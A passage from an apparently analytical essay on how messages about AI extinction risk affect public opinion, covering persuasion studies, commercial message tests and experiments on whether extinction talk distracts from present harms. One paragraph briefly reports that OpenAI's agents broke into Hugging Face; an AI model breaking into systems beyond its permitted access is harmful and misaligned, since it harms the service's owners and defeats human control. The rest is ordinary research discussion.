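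The people who knew least changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The small fall in the experts' estimates depends on two people and could be chance. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

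*Effective AI Outreach*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports an even simpler pilot. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 percent said afterwards that they were more concerned. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison of their answers before and after, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the organiser hopes for.

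None of these studies isolates the effect of an expert's reputation. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a two-round commercial test, came closer. In the first round, the research firm told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the three names with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

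People may reasonably find a real break-in more persuasive than a prediction by executives who sell the product. But the full extent of the incident became public between the two rounds, so the second audience may already have been more worried before the test began. It would have been fairer to show the two messages to randomly chosen groups in the same week.

Even a warning that raises people's estimate of the danger may not make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme, while jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, which would make an intelligence explosion especially hard to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues work in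 campaigning and public communication, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people rather than measuring beliefs.

These studies all tested warnings, and none presented a sceptical expert's reassurance on its own. Researchers have plenty of material for such a test. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), for example, challenges each step in two popular predictions of doom, from the intelligence explosion to a superintelligence whose goals prove lethal. A researcher could give such a critique to half of a sample and see whether their fear fell. Until someone does, the AAAI panel's belief that explanations would calm the public remains a guess.

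### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the warnings often accept that they work, and object that they work too well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The public, governments and research funders have limited time and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Stories about extinction or a singularity are so dramatic that they take up a large share of both.
3. Present harms, such as biased decisions, false information and exploited workers, therefore get less attention than they deserve.
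4. This suits technology companies, which would have to pay for fixing the present harms.

The argument that fears about future AI distract from present problems is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. In June 2023, soon after the Statement on AI Risk, the journal's editors published a piece headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". DAIR had already argued much the same in its reply to the pause letter. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, critics of the extinction statement pointed to stolen data, exploited labour and AI's consumption of resources. Tim van Erven, the Amsterdam researcher who regretted answering the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen"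 for more urgent problems.

A committee of the British House of Lords also considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's view, objects on behalf of poorer countries that wealthy countries' concern with extinction encourages investment in the digital economy while ignoring the people that economy already harms.

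A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gives a reason the distraction might happen. Books about superintelligence contain vivid thought experiments, which make the subject easy to talk about, but the danger that is easiest to discuss may not be the greatest. It is much harder to tell a vivid story about biased software that rejects a loan application.

One reply is that the critics are asking people to ignore a danger that deserves attention even if it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering the *Nature* editorial, sums up this reply in its title: the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. This reply concerns what people ought to worry about. Experiments can help to answer the separate question of whether one worry displaces another.

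Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Each participant was randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

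Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how great the impact would be. If the distraction argument were right, people who had read about extinction would have given lower ratings to immediate harms than people who had read nothing. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could explain a difference, allowing for the number of predictions tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

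| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
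| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a great impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction raised the average response by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step and the rest had not changed. The effect is modest, but readers saw only five headlines.

Only one of the seven differences for immediate harms is negative. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample. The clearest result for immediate harms came from the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could also do everyday damage. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

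Hoes gave a fair summary when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the claim that such discussion is a distraction as untrue. The post also points out that Hoes had called the warnings "sci-fi doom", so she was not trying to help the people who issue them.

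The order in which American fears developed also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Fear for jobs then kept rising.

Yet the ratings do not measure attention very well, because people can rate every danger as serious but have limited time to act on them. Suppose Ruth, the retired nurse, reads the extinction headlines and still considers biased medical software as serious a danger as she did before. If she has one free evening to write to her senator, and now writes about superintelligence instead of the software, her ratings would not show the change. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions straight after a single reading, and used volunteers from Prolific, who may differ from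 the wider public even though the researchers balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

The experiments also did not study legislators, research funders or journalists as groups, although the distraction argument is strongest for them because their hearings, budgets and front-page space are limited. If a parliamentary committee devotes five of its ten AI hearings to extinction, only five are left for all other AI issues, however worried its members are about bias.

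Very little research covers what policymakers, funders and editors think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which focused on adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Records of hearings, grants and front pages would be a better test than another questionnaire, because they show what these groups spent their time and money on.

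Results from the public may not apply to journalists. Carpenter found that the name "killer robots" left public opinion unchanged but seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign against the weapons.
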